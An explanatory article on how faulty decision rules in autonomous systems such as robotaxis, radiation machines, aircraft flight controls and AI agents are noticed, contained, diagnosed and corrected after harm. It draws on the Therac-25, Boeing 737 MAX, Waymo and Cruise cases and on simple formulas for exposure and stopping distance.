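# Correcting faulty decision rules in autonomous systems after harm has occurred

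## What does it mean to correct a decision rule?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include robotaxis, aircraft flight controls, trading programs, some medical software and newer agents built on language models. Each acts on a decision rule, which maps situations to actions. The rule may be code that people wrote, numbers that a training process produced from data, or a mixture of the two. Correcting a decision rule means changing that mapping once it turns out to lead to wrong actions, and installing the new version in every copy of the system in service. Some faults appear only after release, and it often takes an accident to reveal them.

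Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree, which developers set. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, examined AutoGen, an open-source framework for building software agents in which one setting determines whether an agent asks a human after every step, continues until a human stops it, or never asks. They scored ten applications built on AutoGen and placed seven in the group whose agents never consult the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision separate from the agent's capability. After an accident, the people running an agent can change the setting so that it asks a human, even if they do not yet know what went wrong.

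### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish three things that people commonly call a bug. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is what investigators judge or suppose to be the cause of the error.

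A hypothetical driverless shuttle reads speed limits from a digital map and treats every number as miles per hour. The missing unit check is the fault. It has no effect for years, because all the shuttle's streets have limits in miles per hour. Then the operator extends the route across a border, where the map lists limits in kilometres per hour, and the shuttle stores a limit of 50 miles per hour where the true limit is about 31. That wrong number is the error. If heavy traffic keeps the shuttle at 20, nobody outside can detect the error. The failure occurs when the shuttle speeds up to 50 on an empty street.

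Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it produces no error and active once some input sets it off, and most internal faults pass back and forth between the two conditions. The faults left over in large programs mostly have a rare combination of internal state and outside events as their trigger, which also makes them hard to reproduce afterwards. Backup mechanisms can hide a fault for longer still, as *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) points out, because they catch its effects before anyone sees them. And a later change elsewhere in the software can supply the trigger: Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had long had a rule against blocking buses, which sent cars past stopped school buses only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users, according to the company's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety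 Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US road-safety regulator.)

ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary for software engineering, defines these words differently and reverses part of the order. In the definitions that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes from it, an error can be a human action with an incorrect result, and a fault is the form that the error takes in the software. Two accident reports that follow different standards can therefore seem to contradict each other even when they agree about what happened.

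### Code, weights and instructions

How hard a rule is to correct depends a good deal on where in the system the correction has to be made. In hand-written code, an engineer can find the line that compares a distance with a threshold, or the priority between two lines that both apply, and change little else. The shuttle, for example, needs one added conversion. Even a one-line change can break other parts of the program that rely on the old behaviour, but the engineer can search for them.

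A learned controller, typically a neural network that turns sensor readings into steering or braking, has no single line of code that an engineer can edit to correct its rule. The rule consists of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Each weight affects many outputs, so correcting one output can change others. In a simple example, a controller computes braking force as a weighted sum w·x, where x lists the features of the situation. To raise the force by Δ in one situation x₀ with the smallest possible change to the weights, an engineer adds Δx₀/‖x₀‖² to w. This shifts the force in any other situation x by Δ(x₀·x)/‖x₀‖².

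Suppose there are two features, "wet road" and "obstacle ahead", each either 1 or 0. The engineer wants harder braking for an obstacle on a wet road, so x₀ = (1, 1) and ‖x₀‖² = 2. On an empty wet road, x = (1, 0) and x₀·x = 1, so braking also increases there by half of Δ, which the engineer did not intend. If the old version handled empty wet roads correctly and the new one brakes unnecessarily, engineers call this a regression. Real networks have millions of weights or more, in many layers, and the side effects of correcting them are much harder to calculate.

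An outside observer can tell little from a failure about which sort of rule produced it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's functional safety standard, found that learned components have special faults in the layout of the network, the learning algorithm and the training set. But it found nothing special about their failures, in which some input leads to an incorrect output, just as in ordinary software.

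Developers can change a language model's behavior by retraining its weights, rewriting its standing instructions (text that the model receives before the user's request), or adding filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Instructions and filters are quick to change, but they leave the weights as they were, so any tendency that training produced is still there when a request gets past them. In *Deployment corrections*, an early plan for handling incidents with large AI models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list output filters among the restrictions a developer can impose at short notice, along with blocking users, capping the rate of use, barring some uses and shutting the model down. They reserve "remediation" for work on the root of the problem, such as further training, which they expect to take time and a good deal of testing.

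Many working systems combine learned components with hand-written rules, and a fault can come from the way they interact. For example, an update may slightly shift a learned component's estimates, causing a hand-written priority rule that depends on them to apply in situations where it never applied before. Testing each part separately may not reveal the fault.

### Wrong code, wrong specification, changed world

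A specification states what a system is supposed to do, and code can depart from it. For example, an infusion pump's specification might require the pump to stop once air has been in the line for 2 seconds, but the programmer types 20. Anyone who compares the code with the specification can see the fault, and a test written from the specification will detect it.

The specification can itself be wrong. Suppose it requires a building's lifts to return to the ground floor and open their doors on any fire alarm. The code does exactly that when the fire is on the ground floor, and it passes every test. Avižienis and colleagues still count this as a failure, because they judge a system by its intended function, not by the written description of that function. They add that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may dispute whether it was one. So before anyone can write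 a correction, somebody has to decide what the lifts should have done, and that person is usually not the programmer.

A rule can also start out right and become wrong when the world changes. Suppose a hospital's ordering agent correctly restocks a heart drug by product code for six years, and then the manufacturer assigns the same code to a tablet of double the strength. This case is worth separating from a wrong specification for practical reasons, although it could be classed as one. Nobody wrote down the assumption that codes keep their meaning, and Avižienis and colleagues list omissions in the description of a system's surroundings among specification faults. But tests on the day of release would have found nothing wrong, because the code still referred to the original tablet. Rollback, the return to an earlier version of the software, does not help either, because every earlier version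 makes the same assumption.

When a decision rule is learned, it can be hard to tell whether the "code" or the "specification" is at fault, because often nobody wrote a full specification. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022) acknowledges that for complex robots it is not always possible to determine exactly what correct behaviour would be. The training examples then serve as the specification. When the controller misbehaves, its developers can disagree about whether the fault lies in the examples or in how the controller learned from them.

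### From notice to confirmation

Correcting a decision rule after a failure takes seven steps: noticing the failure, containing it, diagnosing its cause, repairing the rule, testing the repair, distributing it to the machines, and confirming that they no longer fail in that way. Each step produces something that later steps need.

Noticing a fault produces a report that ties the wrong behaviour to a machine, a place, a time and a software version. Correction cannot begin without this report, and automatic monitors are weakest where the output is wrong but well formed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Many of those reports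 passed between teams before reaching one that could act, which partly explains why these incidents took longer to bring under control, at an average of 1.12 time units against 0.65 (Microsoft does not publish the real durations). The figures predate today's models, and the study attributes part of the gap to monitors borrowed from older kinds of service.

Containment limits further harm and gives the operator time to develop a repair. It requires only a rough idea of the trigger. The shuttle's operator can keep all vehicles on the home side of the border without knowing anything about units, though the vaguer the idea, the more service the operator has to give up. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* puts containment ahead of finding the cause: "Stopping the bleeding should be your first priority." An interim remedy can be in force long before a repair exists. Waymo tightened its weather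 limits in April 2026 because of flooded roads while the remedy itself was, according to NHTSA (2026), "currently under development".

Diagnosis identifies the fault and the conditions that activate it, ideally precisely enough that engineers can reproduce the failure at will. It depends on the records that came with the first report, and containment can limit it because parked vehicles produce no new examples. Repair then changes the rule to remove the fault permanently. Engineers who attempt a repair before they have a diagnosis are treating the symptom. For example, a cap of 31 miles per hour on that one foreign street would resolve the complaint but leave the fault in place on every other street across the border.

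Many incidents end without a repair in this sense. In the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, code bugs made up 21.5% of the causes, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes, because on-call engineers had little time and used rollback and similar quick measures. These measures restore the service, but whether they also remove the fault depends on how old it is.

Testing provides evidence that the failure no longer occurs under the conditions that used to trigger it, and that the change has caused no regressions. Avižienis and colleagues call the check for regressions nonregression verification. Testing for the original failure has to wait for the diagnosis, because a tester who cannot reproduce that failure cannot tell whether the repair worked or the failure just happened not to recur. Distribution then installs the tested version on every machine and produces a list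 of which version each machine runs. Distributing an untested version would spread any regression to the whole fleet at once.

Confirmation is evidence from real-world operation that the failure has stopped. It requires the list of updated vehicles, so that investigators can tell whether a new failure came from the new rule or from a vehicle that missed the update. Confirmation is still necessary after laboratory tests. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's school bus fix was adequate, since most of the incidents happened after the company had reported it fully installed. If confirmation fails, the work returns to diagnosis.

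Until the rule is corrected, machines still in operation keep following the old one. Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, or roughly 285,000 miles for each day of delay. Companies that run large AI models have less of a routine to follow. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes their incident response as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for playbooks tested in exercises.

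### Seconds, hours and weeks

Emergencies vary greatly in length, and what people can correct during one depends on how long it lasts. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle with no safety operator aboard struck a child who ran into a street near a school in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked car. The child had minor injuries, according to the company's report to NHTSA (2026). An emergency of that kind lasts seconds, which is too short for any of the seven steps. The vehicle acts on whatever rule it already has, up to the point of no return, after which no available action can prevent the harm.

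Copies of one program share its faults, so a storm, a power cut or a bad update that activates a fault in one vehicle may activate it in hundreds. The resulting emergency can last for hours. In that time, people can notice the problem and contain it by halting vehicles, closing a district or rolling back a release, but they can rarely diagnose an obscure fault and test a repair.

Most diagnosis, repair, testing and distribution happens in the weeks after harm. The danger on the street may have passed by then, but regulators and customers want an early answer, engineers want more test results, and the company has to decide whether its vehicles keep driving in the meantime. For example, Topka (2025) asked Waymo in a 24 November email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped driving at the times when pupils travel, as the Austin school district had requested, and whether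 it had a software fix.

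## How long does it take to trace harm to a rule?

Diagnosis often goes wrong at first because people look for the cause somewhere other than the decision rule. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave its first massive overdose more than ten months before anyone discovered a software fault that could cause one. With the Boeing 737 MAX, investigators pointed to bad sensor data about a week after the first crash in October 2018, and the harmful delay came afterwards, while the aircraft kept flying.

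A single failure usually fits several explanations. A red patch on a patient's skin can be a radiation burn, an electrical injury or a reaction to chemotherapy, and a doctor who has never seen a massive radiation overdose will think of the others first. If the fault has a rare trigger, tests the next day tend to find nothing wrong with the machine. There may be no records to show which explanation is right. People also suspect the operator early, because the operator was at the controls and a human mistake is easier to imagine than a flaw in code that nobody outside the company has read.

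The manufacturer has some reasonable grounds to doubt the report, since its engineers know the safeguards, have seen the product work for years, and often cannot reproduce the failure. It also has commercial reasons. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) observe that fear of liability and lost business makes it hard to learn the details of serious engineering mistakes. They had to piece the case together from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson notes in a later account, *Medical Devices*, that there was never an official investigation.

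### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven Therac-25s in the United States and Canada. The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because the equipment that turned the beam into an even field of X-rays absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

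The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical locks against this. AECL did not duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Its March 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number.

On 3 June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during treatment and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said this was not possible. The clinic's physicist later estimated the dose at 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. But the machine's printout of treatment data was turned off that day, and her oncologist at first attributed the redness to her disease or a normal reaction. The physicist asked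 AECL whether the beam could come on without the scanning that spreads it out, and three days later its engineers said it could not. The patient sued that autumn, but AECL still did not investigate.

Seven weeks after the Marietta accident, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The machine stopped often, so the operator routinely pressed the key to proceed, and did so after each pause until the machine locked after the fifth. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected one of the small switches that sense the turntable's position. It redesigned that part and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". In its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL conceded that it could only suspect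 the cause.

This repair made the next overdose harder to recognise. In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped red pattern on her hip. The hospital's staff considered whether the slotted trays that shape the beam had caused it, ruled out chemotherapy, and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed it was an overdose because AECL had just added safety devices and claimed a large improvement in safety. AECL answered the hospital's letter with two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had been working on the Hamilton case only months before.

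On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the console of a Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units where the operator had requested 202. She pressed the key to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient was already getting up to find help. He died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction and suggested an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found no electrical problem, and the clinic resumed treating patients on 7 April. According to the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL told him it knew of no other overexposures.

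Only AECL was in a position to combine the cases, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much that mattered. Suppose an engineer initially gives a hidden software fault a 1% chance, and a burn of this kind is ten times as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, one burn raises the chance to about 9%, two raise it to 50% and three to 91%. A hospital that knows only of its own case stays at 9% and can reasonably keep examining heating pads as a possible cause.

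On 11 April the same operator in Tyler saw Malfunction 54 again, with another patient, who died three weeks later. Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the session with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Both times she had entered "x" for X-rays out of habit, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen. Hager discovered that the overdose occurred only if he made this correction quickly, and he needed practice before he could type fast enough. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error, but AECL was able to after Hager explained that the correction had to be typed quickly.

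The fault lay in the timing of two parts of the program that ran at once. One part set up the beam and spent about eight seconds adjusting magnets. It should have checked for changes to the prescription throughout that time, but after the first pass it cleared the flag that enabled the check, so it missed any later edit. The other part positioned the turntable using the edited prescription. If the operator changed X-rays to electrons within the eight seconds, the beam could keep its X-ray settings while the turntable moved to the electron position.

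The Therac-20 had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew on his machine whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced this to the unusual ways beginners edited the screen. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance for Borger's clinic, and nobody had reason to look into it until the deaths in Texas.

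AECL's repair for the Tyler fault then spent months in review, while the FDA repeatedly asked for a test plan. Hospitals still did not have the changes on 17 January 1987, when a second patient at Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. His burn had the same stripes as the one in 1985. After a week of checking hardware, AECL found a different software fault, which let the beam come on while the turntable was in the position for aligning the patient with an ordinary light. An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident had probably happened the same way. If he was right, the switch repair of September 1985 had left the real fault in the machines for sixteen months.

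In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had customers stop using the machine for routine therapy, a suspension that lasted until August. The changes AECL announced that February included a hardware circuit that halts the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does. Leveson and Turner value this circuit because it protects against a wide range of errors, including ones nobody has found. They think fixing particular bugs is the wrong way to make a system safe. The second Yakima case supports their view, since the patient died after an overdose that repairing one timing error would not have prevented. AECL's own quality manager thought the full set of changes planned after the Tyler accidents, including the hardware changes, would have prevented it.

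### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new, larger engines affected how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when that angle passed a threshold.

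The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the effects of one false reading. MCAS could push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time. The pilots could stop and reverse this with switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them, and it would keep doing so until they switched off the stabilizer's electric trim. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, because Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to approve leaving it out.

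The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors. The broken one was an ordinary hardware problem, but the decision rule was faulty because MCAS acted on that sensor's reading without comparing it with the other's. Boeing's engineers nearly found this fault in June 2016, when one asked what would happen if a sensor was faulty and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

The first symptoms looked to the airline like a maintenance problem. Aviation Safety Network lists airspeed and altitude warnings on a new Lion Air jet from 26 October 2018, several repair attempts, and a replacement angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October. The replacement was itself faulty. On the next flight the crew had trouble controlling pitch but landed safely. Their defect report was incomplete, according to the summary of findings in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019)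 by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, and mechanics did not correct the problem. On 29 October the same jet left Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

Roger Cox, a retired US accident investigator, asked in Fortune (2018) why one crew had coped when the next had not, and why Lion Air had not repaired the aircraft. Both questions were fair, but they drew attention away from the software. The House committee found that Boeing and the FAA were quick to blame the pilots. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, which harshly criticizes both organizations but draws on their own emails and bulletins.

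Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day. Both directed pilots to the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, one that moves by itself, without mentioning MCAS. The directive also required no training. The FAA had deleted the name MCAS from its draft, and its administrator later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse a crew in an emergency, when recognising the runaway stabilizer mattered more than understanding its cause. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She argued that the directive slowed pilots' diagnosis because the warnings they received when MCAS acted on bad sensor data differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer.

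Endsley's objection seems the stronger one. A procedure only helps a crew that realises it applies, and these crews would face several alarms at once. On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS.

### The decision to keep flying

About a month after the crash, the FAA estimated that if the Boeing 737 Max's design didn't change, an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 more fatal accidents over about 45 years (*FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, Marco Eagle, 2019). Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer. He asked why the FAA had let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair.

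Spread evenly, 15.4 accidents in 45 years is about one every three years, or 0.12 in the 132 days between the two crashes. The estimate would be lower still for the fleet at the time, which was far smaller than 4,800. Someone who trusted this estimate could regard a few months of flying as a small risk, particularly since every airline had just received instructions. The assessment led to the decision to let the MAX keep flying, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

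Boeing also expected a short wait, and on 27 November its officials told the pilots' union at American Airlines that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". They defended the original design by saying that a trained pilot was part of the system and would act as the backup. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, took the same view a year later, when committee staff asked whether the discoveries about MCAS had alarmed him.

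The case for flying rested mainly on the pilots, and there was already reason to doubt that they could do what Boeing expected. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had failed to recover from an uncommanded MCAS activation, a result Boeing did not share after the crash. Boeing's safety assessment allowed pilots four seconds to respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board later criticised that figure because it ignored the effect of many simultaneous alarms. A 2016 doctoral study had also found that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a sudden shock. The FAA did not begin its own detailed review of MCAS until January 2019, so it had accepted the pilots as a safeguard before it fully understood what they would face.

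On 10 March 2019, fifteen weeks after the meeting with the union, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. The crash alone does not refute the FAA's arithmetic, since an event with an expected count of 0.12 still happens about one time in nine. But the estimate depended on its assumptions, and nobody had tested the most important one in a simulator with crews who had not been warned.

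Authorities grounded the aircraft that month. The redesigned MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once per event, and never moves the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the control column, according to the Boeing statement in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. The review and certification of the flight control system took 20 months, according to the FAA. Keeping the aircraft in service until the repair was ready would therefore have meant flying with the old rule for about two years, rather than the six weeks Boeing had mentioned.

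### Counting the failures still to come

How much harm a delay allows depends on how often the fault causes a failure, how much the machines are in use and how long they stay in use:

expected further failures = failures per mile × miles per week × weeks until containment

If a fault causes one failure per 5 million miles in a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, and containing it takes 10 weeks, the expected number of further failures is 1/5,000,000 × 2,000,000 × 10 = 4. The mileage is about what Waymo's fleet was driving in late 2025, but the failure rate is invented for illustration. For aircraft, the calculation would use flights instead of miles.

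Further failures are expected only until the problem is contained. If the operator takes the affected vehicles off the road after two weeks, the expected number of failures falls to 0.8, even if engineers need another year to correct the rule. An interim remedy that prevents only some of the failures lowers the number in proportion, so one that prevents half leaves 2 of the 4. The FAA's directive to pilots was a remedy of this kind, and nobody knew what share of failures it would prevent.

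The formula also shows why an optimistic repair schedule is dangerous. If a company expects a repair in six weeks and is still waiting after fifteen, the machines have had two and a half times the exposure it accepted at the start. It is sensible to set a date when the decision to keep operating lapses unless somebody renews it.

The failure rate is the least certain number in the calculation. After a single failure in 5 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it, so the 4 expected failures could be anything from 0.1 to 22. These ranges are also valid only if somebody noticed every failure, which is rarely safe to assume.

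Suppose a company begins a serious investigation only after k reports, and a share d of failures is reported. On average, k/d failures will have happened by then. If the company waits for two reports and one failure in four is reported, that is eight failures. Leveson and Turner cite a study by the US government's audit office, which concluded that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. At a reporting rate of 1%, an average of 200 failures will have happened by the second report. Doubling the share of failures reported halves the harm done before an investigation starts, even if the engineering does not improve.

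### Who notices first

In the Therac-25 accidents, the patients noticed first, because they felt the burn while the console displayed a low dose or none. On the Lion Air jet, the crews and mechanics noticed first and wrote down symptoms without knowing about the function causing them. Newer systems send their operators far more data, and Waymo itself reported the collision with the child in Santa Monica to the regulator. But a company's data only help with failures that its software can recognise. In Austin, for example, cameras on the school buses recorded Waymo's cars passing illegally.

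There is little systematic evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how these sources compare. The Microsoft figures from Chen and colleagues cover only one company's cloud services, and the public databases don't help much. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which presents a new collection of failures by AI agents, compares what the main databases record. The comparison lists harm, severity, the people affected and in some cases causes, but not who first noticed the failure.

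Part of the reason is where the databases get their cases. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes both as dependent on news coverage, with a smaller share of academic articles, legal filings and social media posts, and as likely to share many sources. A failure usually enters such a database after a journalist has decided to report it. The first Marietta overdose, which the hospital and the manufacturer both disbelieved, would probably not have appeared until the lawsuit.

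Developers hold the detailed evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they have full access to their systems and know which tools an agent could use, whereas public databases mostly contain broad descriptions that help to identify trends but lack the detail needed to find a cause. If a developer keeps its incident files private, outsiders cannot check its explanation. Rules such as the EU AI Act have begun to require some developers to report serious incidents.

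Voluntary reports can still reveal that the same odd failure has happened in several places, but they are a poor basis for counting failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which merges several reports of one event into a single record and warns that its reports cannot establish how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common. A rise in reported agent failures may mean worse agents, more agents or more people who know where to send a report. For the same reason, a voluntary database cannot supply the failure rate in the exposure formula.

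People also have few reasons to report. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists missing incentives to disclose among the gaps in AI incident reporting, along with the lack of standard definitions, formats and assessment methods. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, attributes underreporting in critical infrastructure partly to voluntary participation.

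Someone who does want to report has to choose among forms with different purposes. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reviewed the forms available in the summer of 2025. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, collects attacks on AI systems. Mozilla's 0DIN pays for reports of security flaws and passes them to the affected company, and the AI Incident Database gathers incidents that have appeared in the news. If a firm's software agent deleted a folder of invoices and nobody could say why, the firm would have to know whether the cause was an attack, a flaw or a mistake in its own instructions before it could pick the right form, but it needs the investigation to find that out.

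## Can a rule be corrected during an emergency?

An emergency that lasts only seconds leaves no time to correct the decision rule. The machine's actions then depend on responses its developers prepared beforehand, which can also be faulty. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, then carried out a prepared maneuver that dragged her about 20 feet.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

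*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), accepted that people could probably understand any machine's behavior eventually, but they might do so only after the machine had finished its task, when criticism no longer helped. By the time a driver reacts and stops the car, he wrote, it may already have hit a wall.

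Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, because people also need to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner can stop production at any time, but unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene, they had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

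Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal that September. He agreed that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits and be dangerous. A car travels faster than its designer can run, and people die on the roads. But he denied that a machine could have originality or a will of its own. He argued that any intentions a program seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, even when the program learns. He did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a commentary on another of Wiener's papers, he wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

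The two men disagree less about emergencies than this suggests. Samuel was arguing about where a machine's behavior comes from, while Wiener was warning that people may be too slow to interrupt it. They can both be right about the same accident. Cruise's car did what its engineers had programmed it to do after a side collision, which doesn't require a will, but it started the maneuver before any person could see what was happening.

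Samuel's premise is weaker for learned controllers than for his checkers program, which adjusted the weights of features he had mostly chosen himself. The developers of a modern driving system choose the training data and method, but they do not write the resulting rule and cannot read it in advance. The system's behavior still originates with them, which matters for responsibility, but they may not know what it will do.

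Wiener's premises also hold only for some systems. A vehicle or a trading program can act faster than a person can respond, and an injury cannot be undone. A hospital's ordering agent may act just as fast, but someone can usually cancel the order before the tablets reach a patient. People also have far more data than Wiener expected. A robotaxi, for example, records video from every side, though people may not see the relevant part in time.

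### The point of no return

For a vehicle that can only brake, the point of no return depends on the stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

The first term is the distance the vehicle covers before its brakes start to work, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop at a constant deceleration. At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 10 metres before it starts to slow and about 33 more while braking, for a total of about 43 metres. Each further second of delay adds 20 metres.

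The delays are much longer when a person has to respond. In a technical analysis of Cruise's San Francisco collision (Cruise, 2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent reviewed research on drivers' reactions and reported that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead, and within 2 to 3 seconds to an unexpected hazard at night. Those drivers were already driving, but somebody who has been reading a phone while the car drove itself first has to look up and work out what is happening. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that some drivers took more than 20 seconds when nothing was urgent.

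A remote assistant, who advises a driverless vehicle from a distance, also has to wait for a connection. In the San Francisco collision, Cruise's assistants connected within 5 seconds of the impact, according to the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). That was quick, but they still had to understand what they were seeing on slightly delayed video.

| Who or what has to respond | Delay | Stopping distance at 20 m/s |
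|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking (assumed value) | 0.5 s | 43 m |
| Driver, obvious hazard directly ahead | 1.5 s | 63 m |
| Driver taking over from automation, average | 2.7 s | 87 m |
| Driver, unexpected hazard at night | 2 to 3 s | 73 to 93 m |
| Remote assistant, connection only | up to 5 s | up to 133 m |

Suppose an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second. Without braking, the vehicle will hit it in 5 seconds. The vehicle needs 33 metres to stop, so braking must begin within 3.3 seconds. An automatic system with a half-second delay can therefore take up to 2.8 seconds to confirm that the obstacle is real. A driver who needs 2.7 seconds to take over must get the alarm within 0.6 seconds. A remote assistant who needs 5 seconds to connect would be too late to prevent the collision.

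These figures assume a dry road. If the road is wet and deceleration falls to 3 metres per second squared, the braking distance doubles to 67 metres, and the same half-second delay brings the stopping distance to 77 metres. Steering might still avoid the obstacle when it is too late to stop, but it also needs space and time.

For a vehicle that has already stopped, the formula gives an added distance of zero, whether the delay is 5 seconds or a minute. A remote assistant who cannot help before the first impact may therefore be able to prevent a second injury, provided that the vehicle waits.

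### What a system can still do

A vehicle's planner may compute a path around an unfamiliar obstacle within a fraction of a second, but it still compares possible paths using the rule it had when the vehicle left the depot. If that rule gives too little weight to a person lying on the road, the planner will choose the wrong path, however fast it works. Algorithms that repair a rule by searching backwards from a failure cannot help, because they only work after the failure has happened. Except in longer, fleet-wide emergencies, the vehicle therefore has only the responses its developers prepared.

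A fallback controller is one way to prepare such a response. It is simpler and better tested than the main controller, and takes over when the main one nears an unsafe state. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the standard design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha argued that engineers can use a complicated controller that they cannot fully verify, as long as a simple one that they can verify is able to keep the system safe if the complicated one fails. He gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller used sophisticated new control laws, while its secondary controller used laws developed for the older 747.

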